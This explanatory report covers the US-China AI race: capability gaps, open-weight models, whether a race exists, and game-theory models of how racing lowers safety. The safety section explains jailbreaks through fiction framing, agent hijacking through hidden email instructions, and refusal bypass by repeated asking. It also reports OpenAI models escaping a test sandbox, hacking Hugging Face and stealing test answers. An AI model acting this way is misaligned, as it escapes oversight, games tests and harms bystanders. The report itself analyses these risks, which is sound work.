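# The US-China AI race: does it lower safety standards, and do safety failures change who is ahead?

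## What is the US-China AI race, and what counts as a safety failure?

The US-China AI race is the competition between the United States and China, and between their companies, to lead in artificial intelligence. Strictly, a race is a competition in which each side gains from being first or ahead and moves faster because of the other. An arms race is a narrower case, in which rival states build up military capability in response to each other. People disagree about how well either term fits, but both governments treat AI as a matter of national power. *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a contest that will shape the balance of power for decades. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping promoted a new international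 AI organization and warned against one country performing solo.

The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their leading models are closed, so customers send requests to servers run by the developer or a partner and never receive the model itself. The leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba, mostly publish open-weight models. Weights are the numerical parameters that define a model's behavior (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). Once a company publishes them, anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter the model. There are exceptions in both countries. The model list kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an open-weight model from OpenAI (gpt-oss-120b, August 2025) and an Alibaba model, Qwen3-Max, that customers could use only as an online service.

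Sources give two explanations for the Chinese preference for openness, which could both be right. DW, the German broadcaster, describes firms that could not buy the best American chips and turned to cheaper models that were good enough. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) sees a state strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

### Three contests under one name

One contest is military. Armed forces want AI to sift intelligence, plan operations and break into an enemy's computers. American officials and lawmakers fear that China could use powerful models for surveillance, cyber operations and military decisions, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. *Red Lines*, a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, which the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) carried in translation, judged the leading Chinese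 models good enough to support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but found that energy use and slow responses had so far prevented wide deployment. A model's test scores therefore give only a rough idea of what an army can do with it.

The US and China also compete for adoption, meaning whose models businesses and governments build on. Here price can matter more than a few months of extra capability. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one long simulated network attack cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and attributed this to cost, ease of customization and performance close to the best. *China's Open-Weight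 Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the American strategy of having the strongest models could be losing ground to the strategy of offering cheaper ones.

The US and China are also competing to build the first very powerful general system, one able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) notes that the length of software engineering tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need, doubles roughly every four months. Two or three more years at that pace would bring systems that do months or years of human work, and superhuman programmers would give whoever controlled them an enormous advantage. A short lead could grow into a long one if such a system also sped up the building of its successor, but being first would be worth much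 less if rivals could copy the system within months.

A country can be ahead in one of these contests and behind in another, and a safety failure may set it back in only one. For example, an embarrassing chatbot flaw might drive away customers without affecting the research that leads to the next model.

### How large the gap is

American models have topped Epoch AI's index of overall capability since 2023. In data running to about the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

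The fullest measurements from 2026 come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it level with OpenAI's GPT-5, about eight months behind the American frontier (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which came out in June, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. On hacking tasks, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

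To estimate such a lag, evaluators give many models the same tasks and fit an ability score θ to each model and a difficulty score δ to each task, so that the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). They then find when the best American model had the ability that the Chinese model has now, and count the months since. The scores also measure the practical gap between models. On CAISI's published scale, every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by about ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving any given task.

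The blogger scaling01 made a newer estimate for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which appeared on July 16, 2026. Using preliminary results and Epoch AI's method, scaling01 placed it between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, or 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Trend lines fitted to each country's best models gave a gap of about six months. This is one blogger's calculation from incomplete data, but it is in line with Epoch AI's finding in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's comparison did not separate models by country.

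The size of the gap depends heavily on which tests are counted. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI's eight-month estimate came partly from tests that developers had not seen. On one of these, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%, while on a well-known public set of science questions the scores were 90% and 96%. Kimi K3's estimated lag also varies by test. scaling01 found a lag of about a month and a half on a popular index that gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said that China had caught up, as the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* That claim is hard to reconcile with the hacking tests in UK AISI and CAISI's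 *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), where Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models completed 28.5.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, reported a performance gap of about 3 percent. Such percentages can also mislead because two models that both score near the top of an easy test can differ greatly in ability while scoring only a few points apart. The gap in points doesn't show how many months the follower needs to catch up.

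CAISI is part of one of the two competing governments, so a skeptical reader will want a second measurement, although CAISI did commit to its set of tests before seeing the results. UK AISI also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on its own short hacking tasks. Across these tasks and longer simulated attacks, it put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The two institutes work together, so this is not a fully independent check, but it is much better evidence than a developer's tests of its own model.

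All of these figures measure how long ago the leader passed the laggard's current level. The time the laggard will need to reach the leader's current level has to be forecast, and it is usually longer. scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched in April 2026, in about March 2027, 11 months later. The figures also exclude models that companies keep private. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers might well have very good private models. American companies also use models before the public can.

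The newest figure, from late November 2026, suggests that the gap is widening. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind. It lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) among the pressures on Chinese laboratories. A gap of four to nine months is a reasonable working estimate for overall capability, though the lower end is best supported for hacking.

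### What can go wrong with a model

"Safety failure" covers several different events. It differs from a security flaw, which is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, even if none ever does.

In a jailbreak, a user finds a prompt that gets a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Suppose a model refuses to write a program that locks up a company's files for ransom. The user then asks for a scene in a novel where a character types out the working code, and the model writes it. The harm falls on third parties, in this case the company, and a request about a biological weapon could harm a great many people. Sometimes no trick is necessary because the safeguard is missing. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking questions but never declined to build a working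 attack when the request came as an ordinary technical task.

Agent hijacking targets agents, which are models that use tools such as email and web browsers to carry out tasks. An attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. For example, someone asks an agent to summarize their email, and one message contains an invisible instruction to forward any bank statements to an outside address. CAISI tests for this by planting instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents of a simulated office. The user is harmed first and may never notice.

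An unreliable output can cause a safety failure without an attacker. A model summarizing a hospital record might misplace a decimal point in a drug dose, and a busy doctor might not check it. Models often make small mistakes, but a mistake counts as a safety failure when its effects are serious. The harm may fall on the user who trusted the answer or on someone who never used the model, such as the patient.

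The hardest kind of safety failure to picture is misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI models reportedly found an unknown flaw in another company's software, escaped the sealed test environment and reached a machine with an internet connection. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stole the answers to the test. Chatham House treats this as the kind of misalignment AI experts have long warned about, while acknowledging that some critics accuse OpenAI of exaggerating. The incident harmed a bystander, but people worry most about similar conduct by a far more capable system that nobody could stop, in which case the harm could reach everyone.

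What happens after a safety failure depends partly on who is harmed. A customer whose AI agent leaks bank statements can complain or change supplier, but someone targeted by a hacker using a jailbroken model usually has no contract with the developer and may not know which model the hacker used.

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Every request to a closed model passes through servers that its developer or a partner controls. When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer can add a filter, retrain the model, ban the accounts involved or take the model offline, and the change reaches all its users. Publishing the weights permanently gives up that control, as UK AISI explains. Copies spread to private machines that the developer cannot see, and they keep working even if the developer publishes a corrected version.

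People who have a copy of the model can also remove its safeguards. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights, and further changes to the weights can often undo that training. An attacker may not even need to do this. UK AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. A license also offers little protection, since criminals are unlikely to follow it. Kimi K3's license also permits use, modification and redistribution, with conditions for some commercial users, as TechInformed reported.

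However, many customers use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can filter or update the copy it runs but not anyone else's. Permanence is also part of the appeal, because a buyer can rely on a model that no supplier can change or withdraw. Buyers can also keep their data in-house, and outside researchers can study the weights for safety problems.

The gap between the two countries matters for safety partly because of this difference. UK AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as the months defenders have to prepare before abilities now behind a closed model's safeguards may become available without those safeguards. A shorter lag leaves defenders less time to repair their systems.

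### Two questions of cause

One question is whether the race makes developers and governments accept lower safety standards than they otherwise would. Evidence of haste isn't enough to show this, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also compete with one another. A laboratory that cuts its testing short may be responding to an American rival rather than a Chinese one.

The other question is whether the race changes when one country's model fails. The country might lose customers, military advantage or its lead in capability, and its government might slow down, speed up or open talks with the other side. In July 2026, Kimi K3's release hit stock prices, and a safety failure, the break-in at Hugging Face, followed within days. Yet Chatham House complained that the public argument remained almost entirely about who was winning.

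## Are the United States and China racing, and for what?

Two countries can both invest heavily in AI simply because each expects to profit from it. That alone would not make it a race, since neither is necessarily moving faster because of the other.

### What the two governments say

American leaders of both parties talk about a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program", a reference to the secret effort that built the first atomic bombs. Its goal would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of intellectual work. President Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes that line alongside similar ones from a Republican and a Democratic senator. In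 July 2025 the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. President Trump responded a day later that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that there could be guardrails but named none. Amodei himself wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could while keeping their lead over China, according to Chen (2026) in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the state-run Global Times.

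Chinese leaders talk more about their own position and less about a rival. A 2017 State Council plan set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018, Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he called on the country to "secure a competitive edge in AI". Wong (2025) pointed out in *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative* that Xi did not name the United States in that call. After Trump's remarks, a Foreign Ministry spokesman condemned fearmongering and "vicious competition".

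This denial deserves as much caution as the American claims. China gains if other countries see the United States as the aggressor, and a country trying to catch up has good reasons to keep quiet about it. American politicians have learned that invoking the rivalry helps them get funding. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, for *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Speeches are therefore poor evidence of whether either country is racing.

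### The argument that the race is a fiction

The best-known skeptic is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge. He disputes the strong version of the story, in which the two countries are racing to build superhuman AI and the winner gains lasting dominance over the world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes at length from his essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that almost nobody outside the West promotes this one. In his view, the race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies. He adds that many of the people who warn about China stand to gain investment or lighter regulation by doing so.

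Some evidence supports that last charge. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One of the officials later concluded it was just a sales pitch. People in the industry have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China cannot get ahead, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

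Still, people can profit from a claim that happens to be true. Whether this one is true depends mostly on what China is doing.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a stricter definition than most, under which a country is racing to AGI if its decisions on frontier AI are mainly aimed at getting there before anyone else. They deny that this was happening in 2025, when governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, talent still moved between laboratories and countries, and many frontier models were open-weight. They argue that all of this would be quite unlikely in a real race.

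Their point about talent looks weaker than the other two, since Amadori and colleagues cite reports that China had told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States. The evidence on government money is mixed. Amadori and colleagues also mention a Chinese commitment of 1 trillion yuan, but it covers robotics as well as AI and is weak evidence about AGI. The point about open weights has held up best. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July 2026, and a government that expected such models to decide the balance of power would be unlikely to let a company give them away. However, a laggard loses less by giving models away than a leader would, and the best American models remain closed.

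Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reach much the same conclusion a year later. They see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and they don't think China is obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence before the United States.

The skeptical case is careful, but it comes from a small group of people who cite each other, so these publications shouldn't count as separate confirmations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ó hÉigeartaigh for their claim about China, two of the three people who wrote the 2026 paper also wrote the 2025 one, and Transformer's article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote.

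### General AI: companies more than governments

Chinese policy looks more like an effort to spread the use of AI than a race to build AGI. The government's main AI program, AI+, is about getting factories, hospitals and other businesses to use AI, and the publication Transformer found no reference in it to AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most of the country's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, does include a line about exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence", but that is far short of a crash program. The Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a widely useful technology more than a powerful weapon.

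Chinese companies state much bolder goals. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. Transformer discounts these statements because the funding behind them is much smaller than in the US. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

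But Zhipu's low spending may mean either that it doesn't want AGI very badly or that it does but can't raise the cash or buy the chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that staking everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If she is right, their budgets reflect their means more than their ambitions, and spending could jump if chips became easier to get. Some prominent Chinese scientists also think that true AGI will need a body to act in the physical world. On that view, some of China's spending on robots would count as work toward AGI, although an American analyst might well classify it as industrial policy.

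The American government has not raced consistently. Under Biden, officials told Axios reporters in private that every move was meant to keep China from getting to AGI first. Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) notes that the administration resumed sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China in the same summer that it published its plan for winning the race. The administration later allowed exports of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not committed to racing. That is a reasonable reading, because a government that believed AGI would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first would not sell its rival the chips.

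The historian Niall Ferguson separates two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers (Ferguson, 2026). The evidence for a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is far stronger for the companies than for the superpowers. The leading American companies want to build AGI, say so, and spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. Several Chinese companies want to build it too and are only months behind. But there is no good evidence that either government has organized its policy around building AGI first.

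### Military AI: fast growth from a small base

The defense analyst Paul Scharre wrote in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that "there is no AI arms race," partly because of how scholars define the term. They generally reserve it for rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast because each is reacting to the other, and Scharre argued that spending on AI did not fit. He still thought that military competition in AI was dangerous, and that armed forces that believed they were in an arms race might skimp on testing.

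The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, or about 31% a year. Defense budgets as a whole rarely grow nearly that fast. Concern about China was part of the reason. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a panel chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned about Chinese progress and urged a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending.

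That weakens Scharre's argument but doesn't refute it. Spending on a new technology often grows rapidly because it starts from almost nothing, and $1.8 billion was only about 0.2% of an American defense budget of more than $800 billion. China does not publish a figure for military AI, so the two countries' spending can't be compared directly. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States, but his company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in the same period, so the claim needs support from a more independent source.

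Since those budgets, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered the armed forces to build AI into a variety of systems, Lawfare reported, on the grounds that military AI "is going to be a race" in which speed wins. The analyst Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the Chinese companies with the most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. But an army can download an open-weight model without any connection to the company that made it. The United States is clearly building up its military AI with China in mind. China may be doing the same, but showing that this is an arms race would take evidence that Chinese spending or deployment responds to American moves.

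### Adoption: the contest both sides admit to

The two governments' stated aims are most alike in the contest for users. China promotes AI across its own economy and has backed the open release of models. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". *Tokenpolitik*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes American firms competing against a Chinese state that promotes cheaper chips and strong open-weight models as alternatives to American technology.

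There is also evidence here that one side has changed course because of the other. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China that the success of Chinese open models has already shifted American companies' decisions about open release, including OpenAI's. Their admission is useful because they are arguing against the idea of a race to AGI.

The chip sales also make more sense if the contest is for market share. Sacks has argued that the United States is better off having Chinese AI run on American chips than giving China a reason to build its own. Anyone who expects a single decisive breakthrough will still see selling an advanced chip to China as a blunder.

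Whether the contest over adoption counts as a race depends partly on the definition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not call it one, because a race needs a finish line, and they point out that nobody speaks of a GDP race. A company that loses customers this year can win them back next year. There is also no agreed way to measure who is ahead. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), lists research spending, manufacturing capacity, business adoption and military deployment as possible measures, and warns that a careful choice among them can support any conclusion. Adoption has the strongest claim of the three contests to be called a race if the definition doesn't require a finish line. It also gives the weakest reason to rush a dangerous system into use, since the country in second place loses sales and influence but still survives. The exception would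 be a market where early users can't easily switch, such as a country that has built its public services around one supplier's chips and models.

### How a false belief could start a real race

The skeptics still think that talk of a race can do harm. As early as 2018, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's *An AI race for strategic advantage* treated such talk as a risk separate from those of an actual race. If American leaders wrongly believe that China is racing, they speed up. Chinese leaders see this, conclude that holding back would leave them exposed, and speed up too, which makes the original belief true.

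Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a table of payoffs to show how beliefs affect the decision to race. In the version that supporters of racing assume, a country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does. Racing then scores higher whatever the rival does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), so the country doesn't need to know its rival's plans. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing is more dangerous, and winning less valuable, than supporters assume, so they lower the payoffs to 3 for racing alone and 1 when both race. Now a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back (3 either way), though it still does better to race against one that races (1 against 0). A country that wrongly expects its rival to race can therefore start a race that neither side needed. They ask readers to trust only the order of the numbers, and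 someone who thinks winning would bring overwhelming power will reject even that.

The United States began the Manhattan Project largely for fear of a German bomb, but Germany turned out to be nowhere near having one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points to evidence that Western observers have also overestimated Chinese AI progress in the past. It recommends that any government-led AGI project make a serious intelligence effort to find out how far China has actually got. Analysts could track, for instance, how much electricity Chinese data centers use and how many smuggled chips reach them.

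Triolo thinks the prophecy is already fulfilling itself, and blames American chip controls. The most concrete sign of the mechanism is an anecdote. Sacks, the New America fellow, was in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out in July 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark can't show that Chinese policy changed, but it does show how American language can weaken their position.

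Washington's alarm dates from 2017, when China announced its goal of becoming a world leader in AI. American officials may have misread that plan, but they were reacting to a real document, so the idea of a race is not purely an American invention. A country could also make the opposite mistake and assume its rival isn't racing when it is. In both versions of the payoff table, a country does worst when it holds back while its rival races.

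### What would count as evidence

The best evidence of racing is that one side changed its plans after the other acted, in a direction it had not already chosen. By this standard, chips are the clearest case. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. China later restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, and in May 2024 announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry, as Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* recounts. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the pattern of controls and countermeasures a "snowball effect". The metal restrictions look like a clear response to the US controls. The fund is more ambiguous, because China had already created two similar funds, in 2014 and 2019, before the controls began.

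Timing can also show that a reason for a decision was added later. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks, the White House adviser, then said that R1 proved the decision right. R1 may have done so, but a model released the same day is very unlikely to have caused the decision.

A stricter test is whether one side would slow down if the other did. Amodei's proposal comes close to implying that the American side would, since it ties the American pace to the size of the lead over China. But such statements are easy to make, and Anthropic also competes with OpenAI and Google. The American laboratories' next actions will be better evidence. If competition with China drives them, a growing lead should give them some room to slow down. If they keep the same pace or speed up as their lead grows, their rivalry with one another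 is the more likely cause.

The skeptics' case would be badly weakened if the Chinese state began pooling the country's scarce computing power, or if Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models for free. Both are signs to watch for, since either would be hard to hide for long.

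## Why might a race lower safety standards even if every side wants safety?

Two countries can both prefer a careful race and still end up in a reckless one, because each controls only its own pace and may lose if it slows down alone. Economists and philosophers study this problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models leave out almost everything about the United States and China, so nobody can use them to estimate the real probability of disaster. But researchers can use them to identify which facts matter, such as how much each side fears coming second and whether it would notice if the other slowed down.

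### A two-country example

In this example with invented numbers, two countries are each building a powerful AI system, and each chooses to be Safe or Fast. Winning is worth 100 to a country, and a win by its rival is worth 40. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one goes Fast, it wins 90% of the time. Each country that goes Fast also has a probability p of causing a disaster that leaves both with 0, and the two risks are independent.

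If both countries are Safe, each can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70. Now let p be 10%. A country that goes Fast alone would expect 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94 without the danger of disaster, and 0.9 × 94 = 84.6 with it. Its Safe rival can expect 0.9 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 40) = 41.4. If both go Fast, they avoid disaster 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so each can expect 0.81 × 70 = 56.7.

A country does better by going Fast whether its rival is Safe (84.6 rather than 70) or Fast (56.7 rather than 41.4). So both go Fast and expect 56.7, although each could expect 70 if both stayed Safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. When both go Fast, their chances of winning are still even, but they add a 19% chance of disaster.

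The game changes as the danger grows, or as losing becomes more bearable:

| | Both Safe | Fast against a Safe rival | Safe against a Fast rival | Both Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 10% | 70 | 84.6 | 41.4 | 56.7 |
| p = 30% | 70 | 65.8 | 32.2 | 34.3 |
| p = 40% | 70 | 56.4 | 27.6 | 25.2 |
| p = 10%, rival's win worth 90 | 95 | 89.1 | 81.9 | 77.0 |

At 30%, each country's best choice is to do whatever its rival does. The game then has two equilibria, where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Both countries can be Safe and expect 70 each, or both can be Fast and expect 34.3 each, with a 51% chance of disaster. Neither wants the second outcome, but a country that expects its rival to go Fast will still go Fast. At 40%, Safe is best whatever the rival does.

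In the last row, the danger is back at 10%, but a rival's win is now worth 90. Safe becomes the best choice again, although the technology hasn't changed, because coming second is now only slightly worse than winning. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on whether the winner would completely dominate the losers, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

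One answer is that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, as the title of Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* suggests. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call it a trust dilemma instead, like the example at 30%. They argue that people who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage have the strongest reason to race but also the strongest reason to cooperate, because they should expect a race to be extremely dangerous. It could start a war between great powers, and the winner could lose control of its own system.

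Whether the two sides can cooperate depends partly on how dangerous AI is, and people who disagree about which game-theory model fits the race often disagree about that danger. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which each side sabotages the other, and finds that cooperation could become possible once the model includes shared risks to everyone's survival.

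*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) develops a fuller version of the two-country game. Each state either pauses or races toward superintelligence at a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear it little, especially when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, under some conditions, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. Under others, the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, since racing might gain a state nothing.

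Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, though they think the room for one is currently limited. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Their affiliation doesn't affect the mathematics, but the conclusion depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning, which nobody can measure. The paper's 15% figure comes from surveys of expert opinion.

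Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a very large danger need not make countries careful. In this model, the race is already under way, coming second is worth almost nothing, and a disaster harms both countries whoever causes it. Each country therefore expects the same harm from a disaster whether it races or waits, so that harm does not affect its choice.

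The same effect appears in the two-country example if the chance of disaster is 90% when anyone goes Fast and a second Fast country adds nothing to it. Against a Fast rival, going Fast is then worth 0.1 × 70 = 7 and staying Safe is worth 0.1 × 46 = 4.6. So once one country goes Fast, the other does better by going Fast too, and this holds at any probability of disaster below 100%. At 90%, two Safe countries would still have no reason to start racing, since each has 70 and would expect only 9.4 from going Fast alone.

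A country that slows down therefore protects everyone, including itself, if two hurried projects are two separate chances of disaster. If one reckless project is enough to decide everyone's fate, as Tan assumes, slowing down affects only who wins. The assumption of separate chances seems closer to the truth for most of the failures that concern people today, because two companies' models can go wrong in different ways and at different times. Tan's assumption is more plausible for a single system that escapes all human control.

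### Enmity, rivals and information

Real developers can choose among many levels of caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the foundational model of this kind, in which each team chooses a safety level s anywhere from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Each team also has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

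A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill, μ, shows how much skill matters compared with haste. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, so if μ is 2, the most skilled team possible leads the least skilled by twice that much.

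Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

s = μ/(e × n),

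or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, safety is 0.5 and there is a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams would bring safety down to 0.2 and the chance of disaster up to 80%. If the two teams had only half as much enmity, both would choose full safety. Enmity and the number of teams enter the formula in the same way, so halving one does as much good as halving the other.

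Surprisingly, the race in this model becomes more dangerous as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that can see a close rival has a reason to take risks that it wouldn't have if it knew nothing. If every team can see every other team's capability, the most capable team wins, but it has to cut safety far enough that the runner-up wouldn't find it worthwhile to undercut it. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, the model gives no chance of disaster when nobody knows anything, 33% when each team knows only its own capability, and 42% when everyone knows everything.

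When enmity is low and skill matters little, however, the race is safer if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own. For two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk of disaster is 42% in the first case and 56% in the second. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

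The United States and China are probably closest to the case in which each side knows how advanced the others are, since government institutes publish estimates of the gap in months. In that case, the size of the lead determines how much the leader can do for safety without being overtaken. Amodei's proposal to tie the American pace to the lead over China follows the same logic. The model also gives some support to policies that widen the lead, though models in which the race unfolds over time complicate this.

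A race lowers safety standards only if taking less care helps a side win. The argument above assumes that it does, because under the score c − s every precaution slows a side down and a dangerous product can win as easily as a safe one. That assumption is doubtful for much of today's AI. A company won't win many customers with an agent that leaks their files, and work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful. The two-country example is very sensitive to this assumption. If a lone Fast country wins 60% of the time instead of 90%, then at p = 10% it can expect only 68.4 against a Safe rival, less than the 70 it would get by staying Safe. Against a Fast rival, Safe is also slightly better, with an expected 57.6 compared with 56.7 for Fast.

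### When the laggard gambles

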